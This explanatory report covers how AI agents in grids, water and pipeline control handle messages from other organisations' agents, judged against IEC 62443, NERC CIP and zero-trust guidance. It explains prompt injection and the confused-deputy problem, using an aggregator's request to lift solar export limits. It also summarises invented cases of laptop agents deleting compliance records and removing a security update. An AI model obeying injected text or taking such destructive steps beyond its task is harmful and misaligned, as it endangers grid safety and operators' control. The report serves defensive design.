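# AI agents in industrial control: which messages from other agents should they trust?

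## Industrial control, AI agents and trust boundaries

Power grids, waterworks, pipelines and factories run on operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment. Most of it follows fixed programs that engineers wrote for one plant and one purpose. AI agents are now entering these systems. An AI agent runs on a language model and can read text, choose a next step and carry it out through other programs. A control agent is an AI agent that advises on the operation of physical equipment or takes part in it. It may receive messages from outside agents, meaning agents run by another organisation, such as an equipment vendor, a neighbouring utility or a company that manages solar panels for thousands of customers. Some of those messages will be useful, but others will be mistaken and a few may be hostile.

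### The control loop

The basic unit of OT is the control loop. NIST, the US standards agency, describes its parts in the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures a physical property. A controller compares the measurement with a target value, the set point, and calculates a correction. An actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, makes the correction, and the sensor measures the result. A human operator monitors the process on a screen, the human-machine interface (HMI), and can change the set point or the controller's settings. The cycle repeats for as long as the process runs, at intervals from milliseconds to minutes.

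One such loop holds the voltage steady on a distribution grid, the local network that carries power from a substation to homes. A sensor reads the voltage at the substation, and a controller compares the reading with a set point. A regulator, which is a transformer with an adjustable ratio, then steps the voltage up or down until the reading matches. In the simulated grid in *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026), the regulator's set point was 2% above nominal.

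The water example comes from the Pleasant Grove wastewater plant in Roseville, California. Aycock and Lagrange report that chlorine sensors there feed a control system that sets the dose automatically. The operator chooses whether the system doses in proportion to flow, by the chlorine left in the water, or by both readings together through a PID controller, a standard algorithm that responds to the size of an error, its accumulation over time and its rate of change.

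A pipeline loop has the same parts spread over a longer distance. A pressure sensor at a remote station reports to a local controller, the controller opens or closes a valve, and a distant operator sends new set points by cable, radio or satellite. In one layout NIST describes, the control centre collects readings from its field sites at fixed intervals, for example every 5 or 60 seconds.

Loops can also nest, so that one loop supplies the set point of another. An AI agent that can change a set point can therefore move a valve without commanding it directly, because the lower loop drives the equipment to the new value whether or not that value is sensible.

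Office security programmes typically rank confidentiality first, then integrity, then availability. For OT, which controls physical processes, NIST ranks safety first, then availability, integrity and confidentiality. An office can usually tolerate a server restart, but restarting a controller may interrupt a process that has to run continuously, so operators plan outages days or weeks ahead. Many control loops need a response within a fixed time, and a late command can be as bad as a wrong one. The equipment also stays in service for 10 to 15 years or longer, and some of it has no encryption or password protection.

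NIST rules out any security measure that impairs safety. A false command from outside can damage equipment or hurt people, but a check that delays or drops a genuine command can also do harm, so rejecting every doubtful message is not necessarily the safe policy. Where a process could injure someone, plants often add a safety instrumented system, a set of sensors, logic and actuators that brings the process to a safe state once a reading crosses a preset threshold. Engineers often keep this system independent of the ordinary controls so that a failure in those controls does not disable it.

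### From field devices to the business network

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that runs the control program for a machine or a local process. Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) systems operate one level above PLCs. They gather readings from dispersed sites, display them to operators in a control centre and send commands back. A historian is the database that stores those readings over time.

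Engineers commonly sort such equipment with the Purdue model, a 1990s scheme that arranges industrial networks by distance from the physical process. The table follows a guide to AI in OT that the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) wrote with seven partner agencies.

| Level | What sits there | Examples of AI use in the guide |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models |
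| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small pre-trained models, e.g. to spot anomalies |
| 2 | SCADA systems, HMIs | Early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Site-wide systems, historians | Maintenance forecasts, advice to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business and enterprise networks | Language models and agents for business processes |

In this scheme, language models typically sit at Levels 4 and 5, perhaps working on data exported from the plant, while simpler predictive models serve the levels below. The guide gives reasons for caution about using language models at those lower levels. Developers usually build some randomness into a language model's output, so the same input can produce different responses, and a model can also fabricate a plausible reading. The agencies say such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". A control agent that changes limits on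 live equipment operates at a lower level than the typical uses in the table.

The levels also determine which machines may communicate with each other. NIST advises firewall rules that permit connections only between adjacent levels, so a Level 4 machine cannot directly reach Levels 2, 1 or 0. Many plants once relied on an "air gap", with no connection between the office network and the control network. According to SANS, a security training organisation, demand for plant data led administrators to connect the two through firewalls and a demilitarised zone (DMZ). SANS's *ICS410 SCADA Reference Model* describes a DMZ as a staging and inspection area that neither side fully controls.

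Rooftop solar does not fit this model well. Xia points out that readings from solar units and similar devices reach the grid operator through vendors' cloud services and aggregators. Measurements that belong at Level 0 therefore arrive from another company's computers.

### What makes a language model an agent

A language model is a program that predicts the next token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, give the standard formula. The model assigns a probability to a whole text by multiplying the probability of each token given all the tokens before it:

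P(text) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × …

Training adjusts the model to give high probability to the texts in a very large collection. This objective does not enforce the laws of electricity. Rojas and colleagues point out that the model also has no built-in way to distinguish numbers computed by a trusted solver from numbers it generated itself, since both look equally fluent.

On its own, such a model only produces text. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by ASD's ACSC and five other national agencies, lists the external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows that turn it into an agent. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, by Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), describes how these parts work together in a loop. The agent observes its surroundings, reasons about what to do, acts by calling a tool or issuing a command,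 and updates its memory with the outcome. It repeats these steps until a stopping condition is met.

The loop works through text. The model writes the name of a tool and its inputs. Ordinary software runs the tool and appends the result to the text so far, and the model continues from there. The study *VeraGrid-Agent* (2026) reproduces the instructions for one grid agent. A single text assigns the agent its role, names three tools (read a file, write a file, run a power-flow calculation), sets working rules and describes the local grid. The permitted voltage band is a line in the same text.

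Al-Refai and colleagues note that when several agents work together, one agent's actions become another's observations. A message from an outside agent therefore enters the loop as more text, in the same sequence as the operator's rules and the voltage band. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this is a security problem by comparing language models with databases. With the right kind of query, a database can keep commands and data apart, so it will never run a customer's entry as a command, whatever the customer types. A language model has no such separation and only predicts the next token in a stream. Developers can mark some passages as data and train the model to give them less weight, but the underlying mechanism still doesn't distinguish data from instructions. Text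 can therefore make a model follow instructions from someone with no authority to give them, which is called prompt injection.

### Trust boundaries

A trust boundary is a point where data passes from a party with less authority to one with more, so the receiver must check it. One example is the line between a company's control network and the internet. Industrial security standards organise whole plants around such boundaries, dividing each plant into zones linked by conduits.

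A firewall at a network boundary can check which machine opened a connection and which protocol it uses. It can allow a legitimate connection from a business partner without checking how a sentence in the message will affect the control agent once it enters the agent's prompt. A control agent that reads outside messages therefore has a second trust boundary, between the message and the model, which the model does not enforce.

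David C treats the result as a case of the confused deputy, a program with high privileges that someone without them induces to act on their behalf. Programmers can fix this flaw in ordinary software, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable" and recommends limiting the damage instead. The recommended rule, which came out of an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that while a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. The rule is easy to apply to an email assistant, which can do without powerful tools while it reads a stranger's mail. It restricts a control agent more, because an agent that has only the sender's authority while it reads a request cannot grant anything the sender could not have done alone. Some other component or person has to make that decision.

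### A request to export more solar power

Suppose an energy aggregator, a company that manages many customers' solar units, batteries or chargers as one resource, runs an agent. On a sunny day, this agent messages the control agent of the distribution operator, the company that runs the local grid, asking the operator to lift the export limits on a group of solar units.

An export limit caps the power that a unit may feed into the grid. Some limits are fixed; *Development and Validation of a Dynamic Operating Envelopes-enabled Demand Response Scheme* (2023) cites 5 kW for small customers of one network company in Queensland. Others vary by time and location. Limits let an operator connect more panels to the same wires. In *Implementing Dynamic Power Feed-In Limitations of Photovoltaic Systems in Distribution Grids*, Konrad, Gaugl and colleagues (2025) found that typical Austrian grids could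 take up to 32% more solar capacity while losing about 2% of the energy. The owners of capped units still lose income at midday, so the aggregator has an honest reason to ask for the units to be released from their caps. In Xia's version, which supplies the figures here, the request covers two to five units in one part of the grid, each capped at no more than a fifth of the power it could produce.

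The operator has to keep the voltage within bounds. Engineers state voltage "per unit", as a ratio of the actual to the nominal value, so the same figure can be used in every part of the network. On a line with a nominal voltage of 12.47 kilovolts, 1.05 per unit is about 13.09 kilovolts; at a 120-volt socket it is 126 volts. Xia takes the permitted band, 0.95 to 1.05 per unit, from the American standard ANSI C84.1. A request counts as safe only if the change leaves the voltage inside that band at every point of the feeder (the line from the substation and its branches) and on each of its three phases.

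More export raises voltage because it reverses the usual flow. Power normally runs from the substation outwards, and the voltage falls a little along the way. When panels produce more than the neighbourhood uses, the surplus runs back towards the substation, and the voltage has to be higher at the panels' end to push it there. Espinosa Del Pozo, Hernández and Badesa (2026), in *Least-Cost Overvoltage Control in PV-Rich Distribution Networks via Unbalanced Optimal Power Flow*, give the usual approximation for the rise at the point where a unit connects:

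ΔV ≈ (P × R + Q × X) / U

P is the active power the unit exports, which does useful work. Q is its reactive power, which flows back and forth between the unit and the grid. R and X are the resistance and reactance of the line back to the transformer, and U is the voltage of the grid behind it. In low-voltage networks R is much larger than X, so active power affects the voltage more than reactive power does.

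In cited simulations of real low-voltage networks, each 30 kVA of local generation, roughly the output of six homes at the Queensland limit, raised the voltage by 1% to 3%. At that rate, a point already at 1.04 per unit would reach the voltage limit after another 10 to 30 kVA. If the voltage leaves the permitted range, inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid, may disconnect automatically, and their owners then export nothing. Besides releasing all or none of the capacity, the operator can release part of it or have the inverters absorb reactive power, which lowers the voltage.

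Location matters as well as quantity, because line resistance grows with distance. *Allocation of Dynamic Operating Envelopes in Radial Distribution Networks* (2026) calculated limits for a Belgian test feeder on which voltage was the constraint, and points far from the substation received smaller limits than points close to it.

The operator's side has to establish three things about the aggregator's message: who sent it, whether the request is sound, and what the message contains. The sender could be the aggregator's agent or something posing as it. Even a genuine aggregator's request may be unsound, because the aggregator may not know what the other customers on the feeder are consuming or exporting. The content matters even when the sender's identity is valid, because a language model is more likely to misread a page of reasons, assurances and advice than a list of units and kilowatts.

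The last question is what would happen if the operator's agent acted on the request, which depends on the state of the grid. Xia designed the test cases to be close to the limit. Granting a request was equally likely to bring the highest voltage on the feeder to between 1.04 and 1.0495 per unit, which is allowed, or to between 1.0505 and 1.065, which is not. At a 120-volt socket, the voltages produced by a safe request and an unsafe one could differ by as little as about an eighth of a volt, and the same sender could use the same words for both requests.

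## Which messages reach AI agents in grids, water systems and pipelines

The solar request assumes a control agent that reads another company's messages. At least one large grid operator already runs language-model agents that read text from other companies, although those agents advise staff and do not operate equipment. There is less precedent for an outside agent messaging a control agent directly. Agents from two organisations have exchanged messages in a public telecoms demonstration, but none has turned up in OT.

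### Deployments, trials and research

In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC placed language models on business networks and predictive models on the levels below. Some systems in use in 2026 no longer fit that division.

The clearest case is the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's high-voltage grid and coordinates reliability for much of the western United States. Companies that want to take a generator or a line out of service send CAISO an outage request. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports that more than 500 new requests for generators and 200 for transmission equipment arrive every day, and that analysts spend about 40 hours reviewing them per outage day. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, the software company that built CAISO's agents, so the performance figures come from the vendor.

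One of these agents checks more than 500 next-day requests each night in under eight minutes and flags anomalies in a report. Another answers questions about operating procedures and cites its sources. A third monitors critical outages and alerts staff when conditions change. Staff can see the evidence behind each recommendation and make the final decision. California ISO's review of 2025 calls the project a pilot, while Khuhro, reporting on a 2026 conference panel, describes it as live in production. The agencies' table lists advice to operators as a Level 3 use, but language models now do some of that work at California ISO.

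Vendors are moving the same way. Eurelectric's *Enline agentic AI grid operator assistant* describes a product that uses live SCADA readings, market data and incident reports, and puts full rollout at about 12 months after kick-off. Siemens has added agents to PSS E, a transmission planning program that works on models of the grid and does not control it in real time. Siemens says the new version cuts response times for connection studies by up to 50%. GE Vernova (2026) released software for near-real-time transmission operations in June, but covered autonomous operation at the edge of the grid in a white paper.

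Other systems are still at the research stage. NLR, the US energy laboratory formerly called NREL, presents its control-room assistant eGridGPT in *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025). The assistant combines a language model with grid simulations, and one intended use is sorting alarms when 1,000 arrive in an hour. Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026) reports that the US Energy Department is also paying for tools that support operators in real time.

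All of these systems belong to the electricity sector. *AI Is Already Entering The Water Sector*, a September 2026 column in Water Online, mentions warnings about connecting generative AI to critical infrastructure and raises the question of what utilities should be doing with the technology today. That question suggests the water sector is at an early stage. The electricity examples don't show how far water or pipeline operators have gone.

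Little public information is available, even for electricity. In September 2026 New York's utility regulator ordered utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses because the extent of those uses "remains unclear", according to Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector*. The same collection reports that Santee Cooper, a state-owned utility in South Carolina, plans to have agents carry out multi-step processes but declined to say which ones. Utilities may not have full records either. An expert quoted by Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why.

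### An agent for transmission studies

RTE, which runs the French transmission grid, has published a detailed design of one such system. The system depends on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from the AI company Anthropic for connecting language models to software and data. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) describes MCP's client-server design. The application that runs the model contains a client, and each outside program sits behind a server that sends the client a description of what the program can do.

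An MCP server can offer a model tools (functions it may call), resources (data it may read) and prompts (prepared instructions). *Grid-Orch* (Liu, Dong and Lian, 2026) uses all three to connect a language model to a simulator of distribution grids. Its server offers 36 tools. A schema sets the type of every input to a tool, and the server checks each call against the schema before running the tool. The model can therefore reach the simulator only through these tools and cannot run its own code there.

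The schema constrains what the model can ask of a tool, but not the text that comes back or how that text affects the model. In Grid-Orch, each input has a plain-English description, a prompt supplies the standard voltage limits, and a failed call returns a hint, such as an instruction to load the circuit first. The hints are useful because the model acts on them.

*Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) applies MCP to RTE's own simulation software. A typical study is an N-1 analysis, which checks whether the grid would stay within its limits after losing any one element, such as a line. In the proposed workflow, a planning agent breaks the study into steps and a human expert approves the plan. Executor agents then load a model of the network, define the outage, run the calculation and collect the results. An assistant summarises the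 results, and the expert can ask for changes or another round.

The server has 34 tools in seven groups. The largest group, with 16 tools, inspects and modifies the network model, and a single tool in another group exports the study as a script that an engineer can audit. Two problems shaped the design:

- **Continuity.** Most MCP servers treat every call as independent, but a study changes the same network many times. RTE's server assigns each session an identifier and keeps its network in memory between calls.
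- **Volume.** A full set of results can exceed the amount of text a model can process at once. The server therefore filters and aggregates results before the model sees them, and supplies the details on request.

In the second solution, ordinary software determines which results the agent receives first. Picault and Goubet also want the available tools to depend on the user's role, so that planners could change the structure of the network model but grid operations staff could not.

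In preliminary tests, Picault and Goubet's agent completed an N-1 analysis on standard test networks and on grids of the size RTE runs. They give no success rates and leave measuring them to later work. Their system is a testbed whose tools change a simulated network, so a wrong tool call could spoil a study but not trip a real power line. Outside data can still enter through the tools that load networks from files or web addresses.

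### AI tools on engineers' laptops

A plant can also acquire an AI agent without deciding to. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Ready or Not, AI Agents Are Here for OT* argues that most plants have not formally deployed agents in their control systems, but their engineers may have AI tools on laptops that connect to those systems. An assistant may come with approved office software, or an engineer may install one to write reports. It runs in the engineer's session and can open whatever the engineer can, including SCADA displays and remote access portals.

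The article illustrates the risk with two invented cases, neither of which involves an attacker. In one, an engineer asks an agent to make a laptop faster, and the agent deletes old files from a shared drive that holds production records needed for compliance reviews. In the other, a technician cannot reach a remote system after an update. The agent advises removing the update, which restores the connection but reopens a serious security flaw.

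This opinion piece has no incident data and does not show how common such access is. Utility Dive summarises a survey by the identity security firm Netwrix that gives some indication for business in general. Of the 1,889 organisations surveyed in 60 industries, about three-quarters did not fully oversee what AI accounts did in their systems, and 41% let agents access sensitive data and perform vital tasks.

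The laptop also receives email and documents from other companies. An AI assistant that reads them while a remote control session is open then has both outside text and access to the control system, even if the plant has never approved an AI agent for control work.

### How outside words and data arrive

CAISO's outage requests are the best-documented channel. They come from transmission owners, generating companies and utilities, and some have free-form notes attached. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes the system at its 2025 trial stage. One agent scans the requests and notes, interprets them with CAISO's dictionary of operational terms and flags possible discrepancies. Other agents compare a new request with historical outage records, so text from an old request may influence the review of a much later one.

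The models run inside OATI's own data centres, and no data leaves that network, which protects CAISO's information from disclosure. Outside text still reaches the agents because it arrives with the requests they have to read.

Data from aggregators takes a different route. FERC Order 2222, a US federal rule, requires aggregators, wholesale market operators and local utilities to coordinate, according to NREL. *Implementing DERMS @ PG&E* (Renjit, 2026) describes a cloud platform that the Californian utility PG&E has built to manage solar units, batteries and chargers. *Grid DERMS*, a DISTRIBUTECH conference abstract, adds that PG&E is designing an interface through which aggregators' resources can relieve overloads on the local grid. Such an interface carries mostly numbers. A number in a fixed field cannot give an agent instructions, though a false reading can still lead it to a bad decision.

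| Channel | Who supplies the content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outage requests and work orders | Plant and line owners, contractors | Requests and notes at CAISO (Latitude Media) |
| Technical documents | Equipment vendors, standards bodies | Manuals and grid codes, which Rojas and colleagues list among the texts used in grid work |
| Alarms and incident reports | Devices, field staff, other companies | Inputs to Enline's assistant (Eurelectric) |
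| Aggregator telemetry | Operators of solar units, batteries and chargers | PG&E's platform (Renjit) |
| Tool outputs | Whoever writes the tool or supplies its data | Hints and results in Grid-Orch (Liu and colleagues) |
| Direct agent messages | Other AI agents | A research design by a US national laboratory (Khuhro) |

### What existing industrial protocols can express

Companies in these industries exchanged machine-to-machine messages long before language models existed. Four protocols cover much of that traffic. The first is for demand response, which means changing customers' electricity use to suit the grid, usually in return for payment.

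| Protocol | Usual parties | What it expresses well | What its control fields cannot express |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenADR | Utilities, aggregators, customers' equipment | A price or load level with a start time and duration; acceptance or refusal; meter reports | Why a customer wants different terms |
| IEEE 2030.5 | Utilities, aggregators, inverters and chargers | Power limits, operating modes and schedules; device status | An argument for lifting a limit |
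| ICCP | Control centres of different grid operators | Readings, breaker positions and schedules; commands where both sides have agreed to them | A request about something the two sides did not define in advance |
| OPC UA | Controllers, SCADA and other plant software | Values, alarms and commands, plus a model of the equipment they belong to | The purpose behind a command |

An operator using IEEE 2030.5 could send the aggregator in the solar example a new export limit for two to four o'clock. But the control fields have no obvious place for the aggregator to reply that it would accept half the increase if the operator extended it until evening. This restriction is also a safeguard, because software can check a limit and a time against a permitted range.

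All four protocols also have optional fields for free text, such as a notice to a customer or a comment on an alarm. Conventional software stores this text or displays it to a person, but an agent that receives the whole record reads it along with the values.

OPC UA has an information model, a standard description of machines, processes and the relationships between them. With it, software can tell that a value is the temperature of a particular pump and not just a number at an address. The OPC Foundation's *Presidential Welcome March 2026* (2026) describes this model as OPC UA's main value. The international standard that defines the model had a new edition in January 2026, according to iTeh's *Manufacturing Connectivity Redefined*.

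The OPC Foundation (2026) announced in April that it would convert more than 430 industry-specific extensions of OPC UA into formats for MCP and other AI uses. Prosys OPC's *Prosys Forge 2026.1 Released* describes a commercial product that connects AI agents to OPC UA data through MCP. A factory can therefore keep its structured protocol while a language model reads the data sent over it.

Structured requests can also support fairly complex arrangements between companies. Emerald AI makes software that passes a utility's requests for lower consumption to data centres. Utility Dive reports that the two sides agree in advance on the largest reduction, the minimum notice, and the frequency and length of events. The data centre also sets floors that protect its critical work. In a trial with simulated weather emergencies, an Oregon data centre cut its power use by 20% in response to signals from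 Portland General Electric. The utility did not have to persuade the data centre during the event because they had already negotiated the terms.

### Agent2Agent and direct traffic between organisations

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for parties that have not settled everything beforehand. Google created it, and its backers told Axios in August 2026 that it was moving to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP. MCP connects an agent to tools and data, while A2A connects it to other agents. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) describes A2A's aim as letting agents from different organisations delegate tasks to each other without human intervention or custom-built connections.

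*Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026), a case study from nuclear regulation, lists four elements of the protocol. An Agent Card advertises an agent's identity and capabilities. Agents communicate through Messages, track work as Tasks, and return results, such as files or structured data, as Artifacts. In the solar example, the aggregator's agent would first read the operator's card, whose authenticity is a separate problem. It would then send a message asking the operator to lift the limits. The operator's agent would open a task and, if the operator approved, return an artifact with the new limits.

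A2A labels the type of content in a message, but one permitted type is plain text. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) describes the content as intentions, such as asking another agent whether it can defer its requests, rather than the function calls a conventional interface would carry. Each agent also keeps its memory and logic hidden from the other, so the operator's agent would receive the aggregator's request and reasons but could not inspect how the aggregator's agent arrived at them.

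Adoption outside OT is substantial. The Linux Foundation's announcement *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* reports growing enterprise use. TM Forum, a telecoms industry association, has demonstrated its own agent exchanging messages live with one at Vodafone. Vodafone's agent supports staff who plan the company's software systems, so the exchange did not control a telephone network.

In the power sector, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has designed a system in which agents call power-flow solvers through MCP and coordinate with one another through A2A. Khuhro describes the design without mentioning agents from different organisations. CAISO's agents read other companies' text, and Emerald AI's software carries requests between companies, but neither is a documented case of one organisation's AI agent messaging another's control agent. The OT sources cited here contain no such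 case. Their silence is only weak evidence that no such connection exists, because New York's regulator is still asking utilities which AI systems they run.

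## What industrial security standards and official AI guidance require

An operator that opened a channel to the aggregator's agent would have to make it comply with security rules that mostly predate language models. These rules govern which machines may connect, how they prove their identity and what they may do. Newer government guidance covers AI directly, mainly by recommending limits on the tasks and access operators give it.

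### Zones, conduits and security levels

IEC 62443 is an international series of security standards for industrial control. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develops it jointly with ISA99, a committee of the International Society of Automation. The series began in industrial automation, and the energy sector later adopted it. Some parts address plant owners, while others address the companies that install control systems or make the components. Part 3-2 covers the division of a plant and the assessment of its risks, and Part 3-3 lists technical requirements for the whole system. Together they take an owner through five steps:

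1. Define which equipment and connections the assessment covers.
2. Group the equipment into zones, each with common security requirements, and identify the conduits, the controlled communication paths between zones.
3. Assess the risks to each zone and conduit.
4. Set a target security level for each, from 1 to 4.
5. Apply the technical requirements for that level.

The levels rise with the strength of the attacker. Level 1 protects against accidental or casual misuse, and level 2 against deliberate attacks that use simple tools and general skills. Level 3 protects against attackers who use sophisticated methods and know industrial systems, and level 4 against those who also have extensive resources and strong motivation.

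Lecture notes from LMU (2026) give an example with four zones. The business network has a target level of 2, the DMZ and the control network have 3, and the safety system has 4. A conduit should match or exceed the highest target among the zones it connects, so the conduit between the business network and the DMZ needs level 3.

A single number is shorthand, because an owner can set a separate level for each of seven foundational requirements. The IEC writes these levels as a vector, such as (3, 3, 3, 1, 2, 1, 3). The fourth value is low here because confidentiality matters little in this zone, which is common in OT. Old equipment often cannot meet a requirement directly. In that case, the standard accepts a compensating countermeasure, which is another protection that reduces the same risk. A plant can then reach its target without replacing a controller that still has years of service left.

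### The solar request under IEC 62443

Suppose the distribution operator puts its control agent in a separate zone, between the DMZ and the SCADA system that sets export limits. The aggregator's request reaches the agent through an outer conduit, and any resulting command leaves through an inner one. If the operator assigned the IEC's example vector to the outer conduit, the standard would call for the following capabilities, among others.

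| Foundational requirement | Level | What it means for the aggregator's request |
|---|---|---|
| Identification and authentication control | 3 | Identify the aggregator's software individually; refuse access from untrusted networks unless someone in an assigned role approves it |
| Use control | 3 | Check that the sender's permissions cover the operation |
| System integrity | 3 | Detect changes in transit by cryptographic means; reject invalid session identifiers |
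| Data confidentiality | 1 | Control who can read the request |
| Restricted data flow | 2 | Separate the control network physically from other networks; block any traffic that no rule allows |
| Timely response to events | 1 | Let authorised staff read the audit logs |
| Resource availability | 3 | Keep working in a degraded mode during a flood of messages; limit the load |

Higher levels would add protections that matter for this channel. Level 3 for restricted data flow would let the control system cut itself off from all outside communication, which the standard calls island mode. Level 4 for use control adds a second approval for actions that could seriously affect the industrial process. It also extends the record of who did what to cover software as well as human users, so operators need this level, the highest, for firm evidence of which program took an action.

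Use control also applies to the inner conduit. The operator could let its agent change only the export limits of a few solar units. This would restrict the damage a misled agent could do, although lifting those limits might still push the voltage too high.

At every level, the control system must also be able to put its outputs into a predefined state if an attack prevents normal operation. The owner can choose to switch the outputs off, hold them at the last good value or set them to a fixed one. For the solar units, holding the last good value would leave the existing export limits in place. But this protection works only when the control system can detect that something has gone wrong, and it can't distinguish an agent granting an unsound request from normal operation.

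### Rules for the North American grid and NIST's guide

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards for the high-voltage grid. These standards are legally binding in the United States, and fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day.

Most of these rules would not apply to the solar request, because the line in that example operates at 12.47 kilovolts. The rules cover the bulk electric system, which broadly means equipment that operates at 100 kilovolts or more, and they exclude local distribution apart from special cases such as large automatic load-shedding schemes. They do cover a transmission operator such as CAISO, so a request from a large generator would face stricter rules than one from a group of rooftop solar systems.

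Even within the bulk system, whether the rules cover a computer depends on what it does. They centre on equipment whose failure or misuse would harm the grid within 15 minutes. An agent that changes limits in real time would probably meet that test, but one that reviews outage requests for the next day might not.

The standard CIP-005 requires an electronic security perimeter around covered systems of high or medium impact. Network traffic from outside must enter through an identified access point. The operator must record a reason for each inbound or outbound permission and deny all other traffic by default. At the more important sites, it must also have a way to detect known or suspected malicious communications. Remote users must connect through an intermediate system and use multi-factor authentication. The operator must also be able to see and end a vendor's remote session. Another standard,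 CIP-012, protects real-time data sent between control centres.

NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* makes similar recommendations, but they are not legally binding. Besides recommending the layered firewalls described earlier, it includes an OT overlay that adapts SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, to industrial equipment. The catalogue covers access, the flow of information between networks and the validation of inputs. Operators can apply the guide to distribution grids as readily as to transmission grids.

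### Zero trust and one-way gateways

A zero trust system assumes that an attacker has already got in, so it checks identity, context and risk whenever someone seeks access. Older network designs often trusted a machine because it was already inside the perimeter. In *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), CISA and four other US government bodies explain how to apply zero trust in plants that cannot tolerate frequent interruptions. They reject transferring office tools wholesale to operational technology, and they insist on emergency access because an overly strict login could endanger people.

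Several of their recommendations bear on the aggregator's connection:

- **Entry.** Remote users should enter through a jump host, a hardened machine in the DMZ that serves as the only way in. Operators often open vendor connections only for short maintenance windows. The aggregator's agent may send a request on any sunny day, so it would need a channel that is open far more often.
- **Authenticity.** Signing a message usually matters more than encrypting it. A signature lets the receiver verify the sender and detect alterations, and if the message stays readable, an expired certificate need not halt operations. Data that crosses another company's network should also be encrypted, and the solar request would.
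- **Permission.** Controllers can restrict reading and writing for individual data points. An account could change one export limit without being able to change the voltage regulator's set point.
- **Direction.** Data should mainly flow out of OT, with as few inbound connections as possible. Heavy inbound traffic, especially commands from outside, may be a sign of poor segmentation.

A one-way gateway, also called a data diode, enforces the direction of data flow in hardware. In a common design, the plant's side has a light source, the business side has only a detector, and an optical fibre joins them. Nothing can travel back along the fibre, even if an attacker controls every computer on the business side. Many network protocols require the receiver to confirm each delivery, which is impossible over such a link. A server on the plant's side therefore collects the readings and sends them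 across, and a second server on the business side builds a copy that other programs can query.

An AI agent on the far side could study that copy of the feeder's voltages, read the aggregator's message and write a recommendation, but it could not change an export limit. An engineer would have to read the recommendation and enter the change by another route, so the aggregator could still affect the grid by persuading the agent and then the engineer.

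With this protection, the operator gives up automatic control along that path, including any quick response that the aggregator and its customers wanted. A second gateway, pointing inwards, could bring requests into the plant without letting data leak out through the same link, but it would let misleading requests through as easily as accurate ones.

### Permitted messages that mislead

Suppose the aggregator's agent sends a genuine but mistaken request. The signature is valid, the conduit allows the message and the aggregator has permission to ask. The agent adds that the feeder has room for more power, which the aggregator inferred from its own customers' meters without knowing what their neighbours are exporting. All the network controls have worked as intended, but the control agent has received a false statement from an approved source.

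Input validation requirements are the most likely to contain a rule against this. Requirement 3.5 of IEC 62443-3-3 calls for checks on the syntax and content of input that directly affects control. Fluid Attacks' *ISA/IEC 62443* maps this requirement to a rule in the security company's own catalogue about discarding unsafe inputs. NIST's SP 800-53 has a similar control, with checks on characters, length, numerical range and acceptable values. It also recommends screening input before it reaches an interpreter, a program that executes commands, so that the interpreter does not run content as a command.

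That recommendation comes close to describing prompt injection, but it was written for interpreters with a fixed grammar, where a filter can recognise a command and neutralise it. A language model, as David C explained, does not separate instructions from data in this way. Validation also cannot establish whether a well-formed statement is true. "The feeder has spare capacity" is acceptable English even if it is false, and a request for 20 kilowatts can pass a range check even if the feeder cannot handle it.

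Requirement 5.3 of the same standard, which restricts general-purpose messages between people, is a less obvious candidate. At every security level, the control system must be able to block email, social media and similar messages from outside, and at levels 3 and 4 it must be able to block them in both directions. The rule reflects the judgement that such messages have little to do with operating a plant and bring avoidable risk.

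The clause concerns messages between people, so applying it to messages between AI agents would be the operator's own interpretation. That interpretation would be reasonable, because agents' messages also carry outside text with no fixed structure. It would keep out the aggregator's free text, whether true or false, but leave room for structured requests. The draft *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026) would amend the matching requirement for individual components, along with many others.

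Monitoring might catch some bad requests. CISA's zero trust guide describes two detection methods that suit OT because industrial networks change little from day to day. Baseline detection learns normal behaviour and flags departures from it. Specification-based detection defines valid behaviour in advance, so it could stop a request to release 50 solar units if the aggregator's contract covered only five.

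Neither method would separate the safe requests in Xia's test from the unsafe ones, because the two can use the same words and lead to almost the same voltage. CISA acknowledges that interpreting specific instructions or predicting their effect on the process takes a sophisticated understanding of the plant. The guide classes this as advanced monitoring and gives no method for it.

The guide recognises that permitted actions can be harmful. Attackers who "live off the land" use a plant's own tools and commands, so their activity resembles ordinary operation. CISA therefore recommends looking for subtle changes in behaviour as well as controlling access. But a request for more solar export at noon would not stand out, because aggregators have a legitimate reason to make it every sunny day.

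Outside cybersecurity, NERC does have a rule about the meaning of messages. Under its standard COM-002, a grid operator who receives a spoken operating instruction must repeat it, and the person who gave it must confirm that the repetition is correct. This catches misheard instructions but not those based on a false belief, because the operator can repeat a mistaken instruction accurately.

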